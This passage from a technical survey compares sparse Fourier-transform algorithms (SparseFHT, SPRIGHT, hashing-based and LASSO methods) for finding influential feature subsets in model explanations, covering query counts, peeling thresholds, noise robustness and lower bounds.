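Let N = 2^n be the number of possible masks, which is also the number of coefficients. Scheibler and colleagues consider functions with s = N^α non-zero coefficients, for some fixed α between 0 and 1, whose positions are drawn uniformly at random from all N. They prove that SparseFHT finds every one of these coefficients with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, using about

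C · s · log₂(N/s)

queries. C is the number of groups, each group has about s bins, and log₂(N/s) is the number of shifts, n − b. The unshifted masks add another C · s queries. In their construction, C is at most one more than the larger of 1/α and 1/(1 − α).

With 30 features and 1,024 non-zero coefficients, α is exactly 1/3 and three groups are enough. Each group has 1,024 bins and uses 20 shifts plus the unshifted version, so the total is 3 × 1,024 × 21 = 64,512 queries, compared with about 1.07 billion possible masks.

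The probability in the theorem is over the random positions of the coefficients. Scheibler and colleagues choose their masks by a fixed rule, so rerunning the algorithm on the same model and input cannot turn a failure into a success. The user also has to choose the number of bins before knowing s. A design for a large s still works if the true number is smaller, but it uses more queries than necessary.

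### Why three groups are enough

Suppose each of the s coefficients falls into a random bin in each of C groups of B bins. Each bin then holds β = s/B coefficients on average. Coding theorists use density evolution to predict how peeling progresses, by tracking the probability that a typical coefficient has not yet been peeled out after each round.

Pick a coefficient and one of its bins. Let p be the probability that the coefficient has not yet been read from any of its other C − 1 bins, so that it still obstructs this one. The number of other coefficients in a bin is close to a Poisson distribution with mean β, and the number of those still unread has mean βp. A bin is therefore free of other unread coefficients with probability e^(−βp). The chosen coefficient remains in the way only if all C − 1 of its other bins are obstructed, which gives the next value of p:

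p_next = (1 − e^(−βp))^(C−1)

The value of p starts at 1. With three groups and as many bins per group as there are coefficients, β is 1 and p falls to 0.40, 0.11, 0.011 and 0.0001 over four rounds. The decline speeds up because removing each coefficient exposes others. With a third as many bins, β is 3 and p settles at about 0.85, which leaves about 78 percent of the coefficients permanently unread.

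The threshold for three groups is β ≈ 2.455, or about 0.41s bins per group. Li and colleagues list the minimum number of bins per group for several numbers of groups.

| Groups | Bins per group, divided by s | Total bins, divided by s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0000 | 2.0000 |
| 3 | 0.4073 | 1.2219 |
| 4 | 0.3237 | 1.2948 |
| 5 | 0.2850 | 1.4250 |
| 6 | 0.2616 | 1.5696 |

Three groups need the fewest bins in total, 22 percent more than the number of unknown coefficients. *Dense Peelable Random Uniform Hypergraphs* (2019), which studies peeling for data structures such as hash tables, gives an equivalent limit of about 0.818 items per cell when each item occupies three cells (1/0.818 ≈ 1.22). B must be a power of two, so an experimenter often has to use more bins than the minimum. For the 1,024 coefficients above, 512 bins per group would be enough, which lowers the total from 64,512 queries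 to 33,792.

Density evolution has two gaps. It assumes that the other coefficients in a bin are independent, which is only true if the graph has no short loops. It also shows that the unread share becomes as small as desired, but not that it reaches zero. Li and colleagues close the first gap by proving that most of a large random graph has no short loops and that the number of unread coefficients stays near the prediction. They close the second by showing that, with high probability, any small enough set of leftover coefficients occupies more than half as many bins in at least one group as it has members. The average occupied bin in that group then holds fewer than two of them, so at least one bin is a singleton and peeling continues until no coefficients are left. The chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/s.

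Two groups are not enough, even with more bins, because peeling can never separate two coefficients that share a bin in every group. If B is proportional to s, the expected number of such pairs with two groups is about s²/(2B²), which does not shrink as s grows. With three groups it is about s²/(2B³), which shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

The constants for three groups hold when s is at most N^(1/3), which Li and colleagues call the very sparse regime. The proof requires the three hashes of a random subset to be independent, so Li and colleagues have each group use a different block of bits. Each block has about log₂ s bits, so three blocks fit into n bits only if s is at most about 2^(n/3). This limit is about 4.3 billion coefficients for 96 features, far more than any explanation would use, but only about 100 for 20 features. Above the limit, the blocks have to overlap, and Li and colleagues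 use six groups with 0.26s bins each up to s = N^0.73, and eight groups with 0.23s bins each up to s = N^0.99.

*Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (2023) extends this design to features with q possible values instead of two, and *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (2025) uses the same building blocks and style of proof.

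### When peeling gets stuck

Peeling stops early if every remaining non-zero bin holds at least two coefficients. In the four-feature example, this would happen immediately if the non-zero coefficients were at 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. Hashing by the last two bits puts 0101 with 1001 and 0110 with 1010, and hashing by the first two bits puts 0101 with 0110 and 1001 with 1010, so no bin is a singleton.

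These four subsets are the pairs that take one feature from {1,2} and one from {3,4}. This pattern could easily arise in language, for instance if either word of one phrase interacts with either word of another. A third group that varies features 1 and 3 solves this case because it puts each of the four coefficients into its own bin. Scheibler and colleagues show that in one of their designs with overlapping blocks, a stuck set must have at least 2^C members when there are C groups, so adding groups raises the minimum size.

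A peeling run that gets stuck still gives a useful partial list of coefficients. *Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (2011), which uses peeling to list the contents of a compact data structure, describes the same kind of partial result. In the noiseless setting, the coefficients recovered so far are correct unless the singleton test mistook a bin with several coefficients for a singleton, and the remaining non-zero bins show that others are missing. The experimenter can then add another group of masks and continue peeling with the old bins.

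A few unlucky coincidences leave only a few coefficients unread, but using too few bins can leave many more. With three groups, the recursion predicts that the unread share jumps from almost nothing to about 37 percent when β rises just above 2.455.

Scheibler and colleagues found a similarly sharp change in simulations with 22 features, four groups and 131,072 bins per group, in which they varied the number of non-zero coefficients. The algorithm almost always succeeded with about 0.32 coefficients per bin, and its success rate fell abruptly to zero above 3. The limit for four groups calculated by density evolution is 3.1. In another set of 1,000 runs, with about as many bins per group as coefficients, four groups were nearly always enough over most of the very sparse regime, although their theorem requires ten groups at α = 0.1.

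### Why real interactions are not random subsets

A uniformly random subset of 96 features has about 48 members. If trained models have low degree, as seems plausible for language, their large coefficients belong to small subsets, such as single features and pairs. The theorem then does not apply, and hashing by blocks of bits works badly.

Suppose there are 96 features and each of three groups varies a different ten, leaving 66 fixed in every group. Each fixed feature hashes to ten zeros, so the 66 single-feature coefficients all land in bin 0 of every group, together with the coefficient of the empty set. Peeling can never separate them, however sparse the spectrum is. These would often be the coefficients people want to know first. The masks are also extreme, since without shifts they remove at least 86 of the 96 features.

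Filling M with random bits fixes this. A single feature then lands in the bin given by its row of M, and any two different subsets share a bin with probability only 2^(−b). A typical mask in the group now keeps about half the features. Scheibler and colleagues repeated their simulations with masks taken from random invertible matrices and found that these did at least as well as the fixed blocks. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that random masks work as well for small subsets, because the theorem they were testing concerns uniformly random ones. Li and colleagues call the uniform assumption essential to their analysis, though they add that it can be generalized to other distributions. Even random hashes are not fully independent of each other, because the hash of {1,2} is always the sum of the hashes of {1} and {2}. A spectrum with many nested subsets contains many such relations.

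SparseFHT also needs the remaining coefficients to be exactly zero, since it treats a ratio of 0.99 as a collision. Scheibler and colleagues call the algorithm "absolutely not robust to noise" and report that even rounding errors caused problems for very large N. With 96 features and 1,024 bins, each bin is a sum of 2^86 coefficients. In a real model, many of these will be small but not zero, so almost no ratio will be exactly +1 or −1.

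## Recovery with noise and many small coefficients

Even very simple behavior can produce many small coefficients. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that depends only on whether at least one of n items is present. A model might behave this way if any one of ten sentences is enough to answer a question. If f is 1 when at least one sentence remains and 0 when none does, each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets has a coefficient of −1/1,024. A surrogate can safely ignore these coefficients, but SparseFHT can't because it peels only when its ratios are exactly +1 or −1.

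### How the background breaks the ratio test

Suppose f has 96 features and a variance of 1. Its 64 large coefficients are equal in size and hold 90 percent of the variance, and a great many small ones hold the rest. Each large coefficient is then about 0.119 in absolute value. The squares of the small coefficients sum to 0.1, and random hashing into 64 bins puts about 0.0016 of that sum in each bin. A random shift makes the small coefficients' signs effectively random, so together they change a bin's value by about √0.0016 = 0.04.

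A singleton might therefore have the value 0.15 without a shift and −0.09 with one. The ratio is −0.6, so SparseFHT classifies it as a collision, even though the sign of the shifted value is still correct. If the disturbance is roughly normal, it reverses the sign of a coefficient of 0.119 only about once in 700 cases, so SPRIGHT uses the signs instead of the exact ratios.

Measurement error has much the same effect. Each bin averages 2^b queries, so if the queries have independent errors with variance σ², the bin's error has variance σ²/2^b. Small coefficients with a total squared weight of 0.1 therefore disturb a bin about as much as query errors with a variance of 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio is the total squared weight of the large coefficients divided by this variance. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A surrogate made of the mean and the large coefficients has an R² of 0.9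 here, and the signal-to-noise ratio equals R²/(1 − R²).

### Testing a noisy bin

Li, Bradley and colleagues presented the first version of SPRIGHT in *Robustifying the Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform without Increasing the Sample Complexity* (2014). It replaces the single-feature shifts with random ones and examines each bin as follows.

1. Average the squares of the bin's values over all shifts. If the average is close to the background level, which is 0.0016 in the example, the bin is empty.
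2. Otherwise, assume that the bin is a singleton, and find the subset and coefficient that best fit its values.
3. Subtract this coefficient from the values and average the squares again. If the average falls to the background level, accept the singleton. If the bin holds a second large coefficient, the average stays near 0.016, ten times too high.

Random shifts make these tests reliable because any two different subsets have the same sign under only about half of the shifts, so one coefficient cannot be mistaken for another or for a sum of several. A number of shifts proportional to n is enough. Setting the thresholds requires knowing the noise level in advance.

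The 2014 version carries out step 2 by trying every subset in the bin. The method needs few queries, but each bin in the example holds 2^90 subsets, so trying them all is computationally infeasible. The 2015 version keeps random shifts for steps 1 and 3 and adds structured shifts that make the subset quick to find.

### Decoding a subset from unreliable signs

The near-sample-optimal variant finds the subset one feature at a time. For feature i, it compares the bin's value under a random shift with its value under the same shift with bit i flipped. The large coefficient's contribution changes sign between the two only if its subset contains feature i. The algorithm repeats the comparison with many random shifts and takes a majority vote, as in the Goldreich-Levin setting. The majority is clear here because hashing has isolated one large coefficient.

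If each sign is wrong 10 percent of the time, a comparison is wrong 18 percent of the time, and a majority vote over 192 comparisons is almost never wrong. But the method needs about n random shifts with n flips each. It uses O(s log² N) queries and O(s log³ N) arithmetic operations, where N = 2^n.

The sample-optimal variant treats the n bits that describe the subset as a message. For any shift, the sign of the coefficient gives the parity of the bits that the shift selects. Error-correcting codes also transmit parities of message bits, chosen so that the receiver can recover the message even if some parities arrive wrong. Li and colleagues take their shifts from such a code and run its decoder on the signs. With suitable codes, the number of shifts and the decoding time per bin are both proportional to n. The total is O(s log N) queries and O(s log² N) operations, the same growth as for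 SparseFHT.

The decoder first needs the coefficient's sign. The algorithm estimates it by running the unshifted masks about n times and taking a majority vote. Repetition only helps if each run has a new error, so it doesn't help with a deterministic model, which returns the same number every time. An experimenter could instead decode the signs twice, assuming first a positive coefficient and then a negative one, and keep the result that passes step 3. The near-sample-optimal variant avoids the problem because the unknown sign cancels in each comparison.

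With the settings Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the sample-optimal variant would need 73,728 queries for the 96-feature example, and the other variant would need 3,538,944. At 1.7 seconds per query, the first would take about 35 hours and the second about 70 days.

### SPRIGHT's assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that both variants recover every large coefficient with a probability that approaches 1 as s and N grow. The proof assumes that:

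- the large coefficients belong to subsets drawn uniformly at random from all 2^n, and s grows more slowly than N;
- each large coefficient is either +ρ or −ρ for some fixed size ρ, though the proof extends to any finite set of values;
- each query has an independent Gaussian error;
- the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant as n and s grow.

Because the coefficients come from a finite set of values, the algorithm can round each estimate to the nearest permitted value, which removes the error completely. Without rounding, each subtraction would leave a small error in the other bins, and these errors could add up as peeling continues. Li and colleagues say that the method also works for arbitrary real coefficients, but they omit the analysis as too cumbersome.

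They conclude that noise increases the number of queries by at most a constant factor. This depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026) require the surrogate to be accurate on every mask, including the unmasked input, and consider all bounded functions with at most s non-zero coefficients, where s is at most n. Without noise, about s · n queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With noise, the number needed grows as n · s², even if the algorithm can choose each query after seeing the earlier results. The two results are compatible because SPRIGHT's assumptions let it recover the coefficients exactly, which leaves no error on any mask, while the lower bound also covers functions that violate those assumptions.

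### SPRIGHT's simulations

Li and colleagues tested both variants on artificial functions with 14 features and 10, 20 or 40 non-zero coefficients, placed at random. They used three groups of masks, each with about as many bins as the function had non-zero coefficients, and signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 20 decibels (about 0.3 to 100). The near-sample-optimal variant was more robust to noise. They attribute this to its larger number of samples and to the simple code they chose for the other variant.

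These tests show that the decoding works, but only the sample-optimal variant saved queries. A function of 14 features has 16,384 values, and an ordinary transform reads each of them once. By the paper's formula, the near-sample-optimal variant read 18,816 values for 10 coefficients and 75,264 for 40, counting repeats. The sample-optimal variant read between 2,688 and 10,752.

The 2014 simulations have the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that, with 14 features and 64 coefficients, recovery under noise required about four times as many shifts as SparseFHT uses. With their four groups of 128 bins, that comes to 38,912 readings.

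Another set of tests varied the number of features from 7 to 17 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and recorded results only for settings where more than 95 percent of runs succeeded. At 17 features and 40 coefficients, the sample-optimal variant needs 13,056 readings, about a tenth of the function's 131,072 values. Each additional feature doubles the number of values but adds only 768 readings, so the fraction needed shrinks quickly.

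### Hashing without assuming random subsets

*Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) removes the assumption that the large coefficients belong to random subsets. It uses a random matrix to hash coefficients into B bins, so a given coefficient collides with any of the others with probability at most s/B, whichever subsets they belong to. Because the randomness now comes from the choice of masks, the experimenter can retry after a failure with new ones.

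Peeling is harder to analyze without random subsets, so Amrollahi and colleagues work in rounds. Each round uses a new random matrix, subtracts the coefficients found so far from the new bins, and reads the remaining singletons. With high probability, a round reduces the number of errors to at most an eighth. These errors include coefficients that earlier rounds got wrong, which later rounds can correct. Each round uses a quarter as many bins as the one before, so the first round accounts for most of the queries and computation. All the queries are non-adaptive.

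### Finding a small subset with few shifts

Identifying an arbitrary subset takes about n shifts per bin, but identifying a small subset takes far fewer. For example, 96 features form about 65 million subsets of at most five features, and 26 bits are enough to tell these subsets apart.

Amrollahi and colleagues start with subsets of one feature. For example, eight features can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, and the subset might contain only feature 6, which is 110. The first shift flips all eight features. The coefficient changes sign, which shows that the subset is not empty. Three more shifts follow, one for each binary digit, and each flips the features that have a 1 in that digit. The coefficient changes sign for the first and second digits but not for the last, so the feature is 110. This takes four shifts, and 1,024 features would take 11.

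This fails for the pair {2, 6}, because a shift that flips both features leaves the sign unchanged, and the subset looks empty. The algorithm therefore divides the features into random groups and runs the same search within each group. If features 2 and 6 fall into different groups, each search finds one of them. With enough groups, most members of a small subset are alone in their group. The algorithm then removes the features it has found and repeats the process with new groups to find the rest. The number of shifts grows as d · log n, where d is the largest subset size, and the total number of queries grows as s · d · log n. According to Wendler and colleagues, the method needs about n · s queries if subsets can have any size.

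The constants in the proof are large, though. For d = 5, the proven design needs 1,024 groups in the first round and about 16,000 shifts in total for 96 features, while single-feature shifts would need only 96. The bound thus describes how the number of shifts grows with n, but the proven design is worse than single-feature shifts for inputs of this length.

### Experiments on graphs

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the exact version of their algorithm by using it to find the edges of a hidden graph. A query divides the vertices into two sets and returns the total weight of the edges between them. This function has one non-zero coefficient for each edge, on the pair of vertices it connects, plus one for the empty set. The graphs came from snapshots of an internet routing network and had 50 randomly chosen edges. They compared their algorithm with a compressed-sensing algorithm by Stobbe and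 Krause, which considers every possible edge.

| Vertices | Possible edges | Queries, compressed sensing | Time, compressed sensing | Queries, Amrollahi et al. | Time, Amrollahi et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2,415 | 767 | 1.14 s | 6,428 | 0.85 s |
| 110 | 5,995 | 850 | 3.00 s | 6,491 | 0.82 s |
| 210 | 21,945 | 965 | 8.24 s | 7,271 | 1.28 s |
| 800 | 319,600 | not run | too slow | 9,646 | 3.60 s |

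The new algorithm needs less computation time but about eight times as many queries. For up to 110 vertices, it uses more queries than there are possible edges, so solving a linear system with one unknown per edge would take fewer. If each query is a language model run that takes 1.7 seconds, then with 210 features the additional 6,306 queries would take three hours and save seven seconds of computation. The algorithm becomes attractive when there are too many candidate subsets to list, as with 800 vertices or with subsets larger than pairs.

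The functions in these experiments are exactly sparse and free of noise. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (2019) criticized the lack of any comparison between the exact and noise-tolerant versions.

### Functions that are only approximately sparse

The noise-tolerant version makes no assumption about the small coefficients. Amrollahi and colleagues define the head of a function as its s largest coefficients on subsets of at most d features. The tail is all the other coefficients, including any large ones on subsets of more than d features. With probability at least 9/10, the sum of squared errors in the recovered coefficients is at most (1 + δ) times the sum of the squared tail coefficients. The number of queries grows as s · d · log n · log(d log n), slightly more than the exact version needs.

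By Parseval's identity, this guarantee applies to faithfulness. If the best surrogate with s terms of degree d has an R² of 0.9 and δ is 0.1, then the recovered surrogate has an R² of at least 0.89. But the guarantee is relative to the best such surrogate, so if that surrogate's R² is only 0.3, the recovered one is guaranteed only slightly less than 0.3.

It also doesn't guarantee that the list of subsets is right. In the same example, with a variance of 1, the permitted additional error is 0.01, the same as the error from leaving out one coefficient of 0.1. An explanation could therefore be faithful on average and still miss an interaction that a user would want to know about.

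Peeling can achieve a similar guarantee when the experimenter can design the linear measurements freely. *ℓ2/ℓ2 Sparse Recovery via Weighted Hypergraph Peeling* (2025) proves that peeling then recovers most of the weight of a vector's largest entries. Model queries are more restricted, because each one returns a signed sum of all 2^n coefficients.

### Which assumptions fit a model

SPRIGHT's least realistic assumption, like SparseFHT's, is that the subsets with non-zero coefficients are uniformly random. Kang and colleagues report that the subsets they find mostly have fewer than five features. SPRIGHT's theorem does not cover such spectra, though the algorithm may still work on them. In a noiseless experiment, Li and colleagues used SPRIGHT to recover networks of 50 to 400 nodes with three to nine connections, each joining up to six nodes. The non-zero coefficients in that experiment all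 belong to small, overlapping subsets.

A neural network's coefficients are also unlikely to come from a finite set of values, because its interactions vary continuously in strength. The weaker interactions are much harder to decode. In the 96-feature example, a coefficient a third as large as the others is about the same size as the background, which reverses its sign in roughly one case in six.

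In a deterministic model, the background consists of the model's own small coefficients, but it can still resemble independent Gaussian noise. Random shifts give these coefficients signs that behave much like random ones, so their sum in a bin is roughly normal if the bin holds many of them and none dominates. However, the errors are not independent between similar shifts, because flipping one feature changes the signs of only the small coefficients whose subsets contain it. If most of the small coefficients have small subsets, the background barely changes between the two shifts that the near-sample-optimal variant compares. A strong background then tends to make the variant miss features that belong to the subset, but seldom makes it add wrong ones.

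The size of the background has to be measured and can differ from one input to the next. Kang and colleagues tried the original SPRIGHT algorithm on language and vision models and report that it failed on every problem they considered. They do not say which assumption caused the failure. Their algorithm, SPEX, keeps the random hashing but uses shifts designed for small subsets, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

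## Query counts compared with enumerating feature subsets

An algorithm that finds influential subsets first queries the model, then examines candidate subsets. Each query requires a run of the model, while examining candidates takes computation and memory but no further runs. The number of queries and the number of candidates are easy to confuse because both can grow as n^d. For 100 features, there are 79,375,496 subsets of at most five features, counting the empty set, and an algorithm can examine all of them after only a few thousand queries. The shorthand n^d gives 100^5, or ten billion, which is about 126 times too many, mainly because it counts every ordering of the same five features separately.

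### Three forms of brute force

The full transform runs all 2^n masks. It gives every coefficient exactly, without any assumption about sparsity or degree.

Low-degree regression lists every subset of at most d features and treats each subset's coefficient as an unknown. Each mask supplies one equation, because the output equals the sum of the coefficients, each multiplied by a known sign. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many masks as unknowns. LASSO, regression with an added penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, can use far fewer. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of subsets to explain the outputs.

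Interaction indices also score every subset up to a chosen size. Faith-Banzhaf fits the surrogate with the smallest mean squared error over uniformly random masks. Kang and colleagues show that this surrogate contains exactly the Fourier coefficients of f up to the chosen size, rewritten as scores for features that are present together. Faith-Shap gives more weight to masks that keep or remove almost all features. SHAP-IQ estimates several such indices from sampled masks.

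Kang and colleagues gave all these methods the same number of masks as SPEX, so the indices were limited by computing time, not queries. On film reviews, they ran fourth-order indices for up to 15 words, third-order indices for up to 31 and second-order indices for up to 63. The largest of these fits has only 4,992 subsets, and a regression can handle far more, so the limits come more from the software than from enumeration. In an appendix, they acknowledge that listing all the subsets is feasible when n and d are moderate. They also report that LASSO on parity functions typically gives more faithful surrogates than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap.

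### Why LASSO needs few queries

Suppose f has mean 0 and variance 1, and s coefficients of equal size account for all of the variance, so each has absolute value 1/√s. An experimenter runs q random masks and uses the same outputs to estimate the coefficient of each of M candidate subsets. If a subset's true coefficient is zero, its estimate is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√q, and the chance that it exceeds half the size of a nonzero coefficient is at most about e^(−q/(8s)). The expected number of these false alarms is at most about M · e^(−q/(8s)), which falls below 1 once q exceeds 8 · s · ln M. For a fixed s, the number of queries therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

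LASSO fits all the coefficients together instead of testing them one at a time, but its query count grows in the same way. Candès and Plan (2010) proved this in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* for random equations that meet two conditions. The signs of any two different subsets must be uncorrelated, which holds here because parity functions are orthogonal. No entry in the equations may be much larger than the others, and here every entry is +1 or −1, the best possible case. Without noise, on the order of s · log M random masks are then enough to recover any fixed function with s non-zero coefficients among M candidates, with high probability. To recover the function, one chooses the coefficient list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that reproduce the outputs. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions*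 (2026) applies the same theorem to a known list of candidate parity functions.

If the candidates are all subsets of at most d features, log M is at most about d · log n, so LASSO needs on the order of s · d · log n queries. The theorem does not give the constant, but in the graph experiments of Amrollahi and colleagues, a compressed-sensing method used roughly 1.9 · s · ln M queries in all three cases where they ran it.

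Real spectra also have many small coefficients. Those on subsets larger than d have no column in the regression, so they act much like noise. Candès and Plan's guarantee allows for noise and for small coefficients on the listed subsets, but its error bound includes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients left out, divided by √s. Amrollahi and colleagues' guarantee for hashing depends instead on the sum of squares, which can be much smaller. With s = 100 and 10,000 leftover coefficients of 0.001 each, Candès and Plan's term is 10/10 = 1, while the root of the sum of squares is 0.1. LASSO may do better in practice than its bound implies.

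The masks must also be uniformly random. If each feature is kept with probability 0.9, the parity of a single feature averages −0.8 instead of 0, and different parity functions become correlated. *RIPless compressed sensing from anisotropic measurements* (2012) proves that sparse recovery still works with such masks, but the theorem's query count includes an extra factor that depends on the mask distribution.

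### What hashing saves

Increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of subsets of at most five features by about 100,000 but raises LASSO's query count by only about 60 percent. The following estimates assume 100 large coefficients, the constant of 1.9, the 1.7 seconds per query that Butler and colleagues measured, and a processor that performs a trillion simple operations per second.

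| | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets of at most five features | 79 million | 8.3 trillion |
| Queries for LASSO | 3,500 | 5,700 |
| Time for the queries | 1.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Memory for all the signs, at one bit each | 35 gigabytes | 5.9 million gigabytes |
| Time for one pass over all the signs | 0.3 seconds | 13 hours |

A program can recompute the signs as needed instead of storing them, but LASSO solvers make many passes. A hundred passes would take half a minute for 100 features and about 55 days for 1,000. LASSO is therefore a reasonable choice for 100 features, where the model runs still take most of the time, but it is impractical for 1,000, even though it would need only a few thousand queries.

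Hashing avoids this computation because it reads each subset from the signs in a bin instead of listing the candidates. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, the running time of their algorithm grows as s · n times logarithmic factors. But hashing does not use fewer queries than LASSO, as the graph experiments showed.

Hashing saves queries compared with methods that ignore sparsity. The classic example of such a method is the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which estimates every coefficient up to degree d from random masks and keeps all the estimates. With q masks, each estimate has a squared error of about 1/q, so M estimates have a total error of about M/q. For 100 features and degree 5, a mean squared error of 0.1 would take about 800 million queries. Kang and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale, finding that third- and fourth-order models often had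 too few masks for a good fit. Their smallest design uses 1,344 masks for inputs of 16 to 31 features, where a third-order model can have up to 4,992 unknowns.

These savings come from sparsity, so LASSO achieves them too. Even the low-degree algorithm improves greatly if it discards small estimates, since most of the error comes from coefficients close to zero. In *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021), Eskenazis and Ivanisvili prove that the number of queries then grows only as log n for any function of degree d with values between −1 and 1. They don't need to assume sparsity because the Bohnenblust-Hille inequality limits how many sizable coefficients such a function can have, regardless of n. But the query count also contains the factor ε^(−d−1), where ε is the permitted mean squared error. This factor is a million for ε = 0.1 and d = 5, and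 the formula includes a constant that grows rapidly with d.

Hashing also avoids the need to list candidate subsets. LASSO can only find subsets on its list, and there are too many subsets of up to 20 features out of 100 for any computer to list. SPRIGHT and the general version of Amrollahi and colleagues' algorithm can find a subset of any size with on the order of s · n queries.

### Upper bounds and their assumptions

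The two tables below omit constant factors, which can differ greatly between methods. Every method listed is non-adaptive. "Chosen" masks follow a design, while "random" masks are independent and uniform. Query noise has standard deviation σ, and δ is the allowed failure probability.

For spectra with subsets of any size:

| Method | Assumed spectrum | Masks and noise | Guarantee | Queries | Subsets listed |
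|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transform | any | all masks, no noise | exact | 2^n | all 2^n |
| SparseFHT | s non-zero coefficients on uniformly random subsets | chosen, no noise | exact | s · log(2^n/s) | none |
| SPRIGHT, sample-optimal | as for SparseFHT, with finitely many possible values | chosen, Gaussian noise | exact | s · n | none |
| LASSO on all subsets | any s non-zero coefficients | random, no noise | exact | s · n | all 2^n |
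| Thresholding, by van Doornmalen and colleagues | any s ≤ n non-zero coefficients | random, with noise | error at most ε on every mask | n · s² · (σ² + 1)/ε² | all 2^n |

For subsets of at most d features:

| Method | Assumed spectrum | Masks and noise | Guarantee | Queries | Subsets listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree algorithm | any, degree at most d | random, no noise | mean squared error ε | (n^d/ε) · log(n^d/δ) | about n^d/d! |
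| Eskenazis and Ivanisvili | any, degree at most d | random, no noise | mean squared error ε | log(n/δ) · ε^(−d−1), for fixed d | about n^d/d! |
| LASSO | any s non-zero coefficients | random, no noise | exact | s · d · log n | about n^d/d! |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, exact version | any s non-zero coefficients | chosen, no noise | exact | s · d · log n | none |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, noise-tolerant version | any | chosen, arbitrary small coefficients | squared error close to that of the best s-term surrogate | s · d · log n · log(d log n) | none |
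| Least squares, by van Doornmalen and colleagues | any, degree at most d | chosen, with noise | error at most ε on every mask | n^(d+1) · σ²/ε², for fixed d and large enough noise | about n^d/d! |

Methods with the same guarantee need similar numbers of queries, whether or not they list the subsets. In the second table, LASSO and the exact hashing algorithm both need on the order of s · d · log n queries. Limiting the degree reduces the query count much less than it reduces the number of subsets to list. For 100 features, listing only subsets of at most five features cuts the list from about 10^30 subsets to 79 million, but ln M falls only from 69 to 18, so the query count falls by a factor of less than four.

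### Lower bounds

If an experimenter already knew which s coefficients were non-zero, s well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for them. Any further queries go toward finding which coefficients are non-zero. *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) proves that, with random masks, it takes at least on the order of s · (n − log₂ s) masks to learn exactly every function that has s non-zero coefficients and only takes the values 0 and 1.

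The hard cases in the proof are functions that equal 1 only if the mask satisfies log₂ s conditions, each on whether it keeps an even or odd number of features from some subset. On average, only one random mask in s satisfies all the conditions, and identifying the conditions takes about n − log₂ s of these satisfying masks, or about s(n − log₂ s) random masks in total. LASSO on all 2^n subsets needs on the order of s · n masks, so it is close to the best possible for random masks, at least when s is far below 2^n.

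The bound is weaker if the subsets are small or the experimenter can choose the masks. Suppose f is 1 if five particular features out of 100 are all present and 0 otherwise. This function has 32 non-zero coefficients, so the formula gives 32 × 95 = 3,040, ignoring the constant. If the experimenter knows that f has this form, any mask with an output of 1 rules out every feature it removes. A random mask rules out a given irrelevant feature with probability 1/64, so 480 random masks rule out all 95 with at least 95 percent probability. With chosen masks, 101 queries are enough, one on the full input and one with each feature removed in turn. The output drops to 0 only when the removed feature is one of the five. This works only because the form of f is known.

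These results concern a single function and newly drawn masks. More masks may be needed if one set must work for every s-sparse function at once. Haviv and Regev (2015), in *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices*, prove that on the order of s · log² s · n random masks are enough. Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues (2019), in *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices*, prove that at least s · log s · log(2^n/s) are necessary, up to a constant. With fewer masks, some non-zero function with only 2s coefficients is zero on every mask in the set. This function is the difference between two s-sparse functions, so those two have the same value on every mask and cannot be distinguished.

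The lower bound matters little for explanations, though, because its proof requires s to be at least n^12, far more subsets than anyone could read. Reusing one set of masks for many inputs is also less risky than the stricter requirement suggests, since each explanation still has its own high probability of success.

Van Doornmalen and colleagues give the only lower bounds here that also apply to adaptive queries. They require accuracy to within ε on every mask, which is much harder to achieve than accuracy on average. For example, if a surrogate has an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of each of 100 single features, its root-mean-square error is 0.1, but it is off by 1 on the mask where all the errors have the same sign.

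For functions of degree d without noise, this requirement makes brute force nearly unavoidable. Each query gives one linear equation in M unknown coefficients. With fewer than M queries, some non-zero function of degree d is zero on every mask tried, so the queries cannot distinguish it from the zero function. Van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm needs exactly M queries and that a randomized one needs at least M/2. For 100 features and degree 5, M/2 is about 40 million, so low degree alone does not make accuracy on every mask practical.

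With noise, the number of queries grows as n^(d+1) instead of n^d for functions of fixed degree d, and as n · s² instead of about s · n for sparse functions. Both counts with noise are also proportional to σ²/ε².

The proof for sparse functions uses k features as switches, with k proportional to s, and multiplies each switch by an unknown parity of the remaining features. The function is the sum of these k products, scaled by 4ε/k. To be accurate within ε on every mask, a surrogate must get most of the k parities right. Swapping one parity for another changes an output by at most 8ε/k, which is small compared with the noise, so distinguishing among the 2^(n−k) possible parities takes on the order of n · (kσ/ε)² queries.

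| Functions | Masks | Noise | Requirement | Queries, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s non-zero coefficients, values 0 and 1 | random | no | exact recovery | s · (n − log₂ s) | Haviv and Regev |
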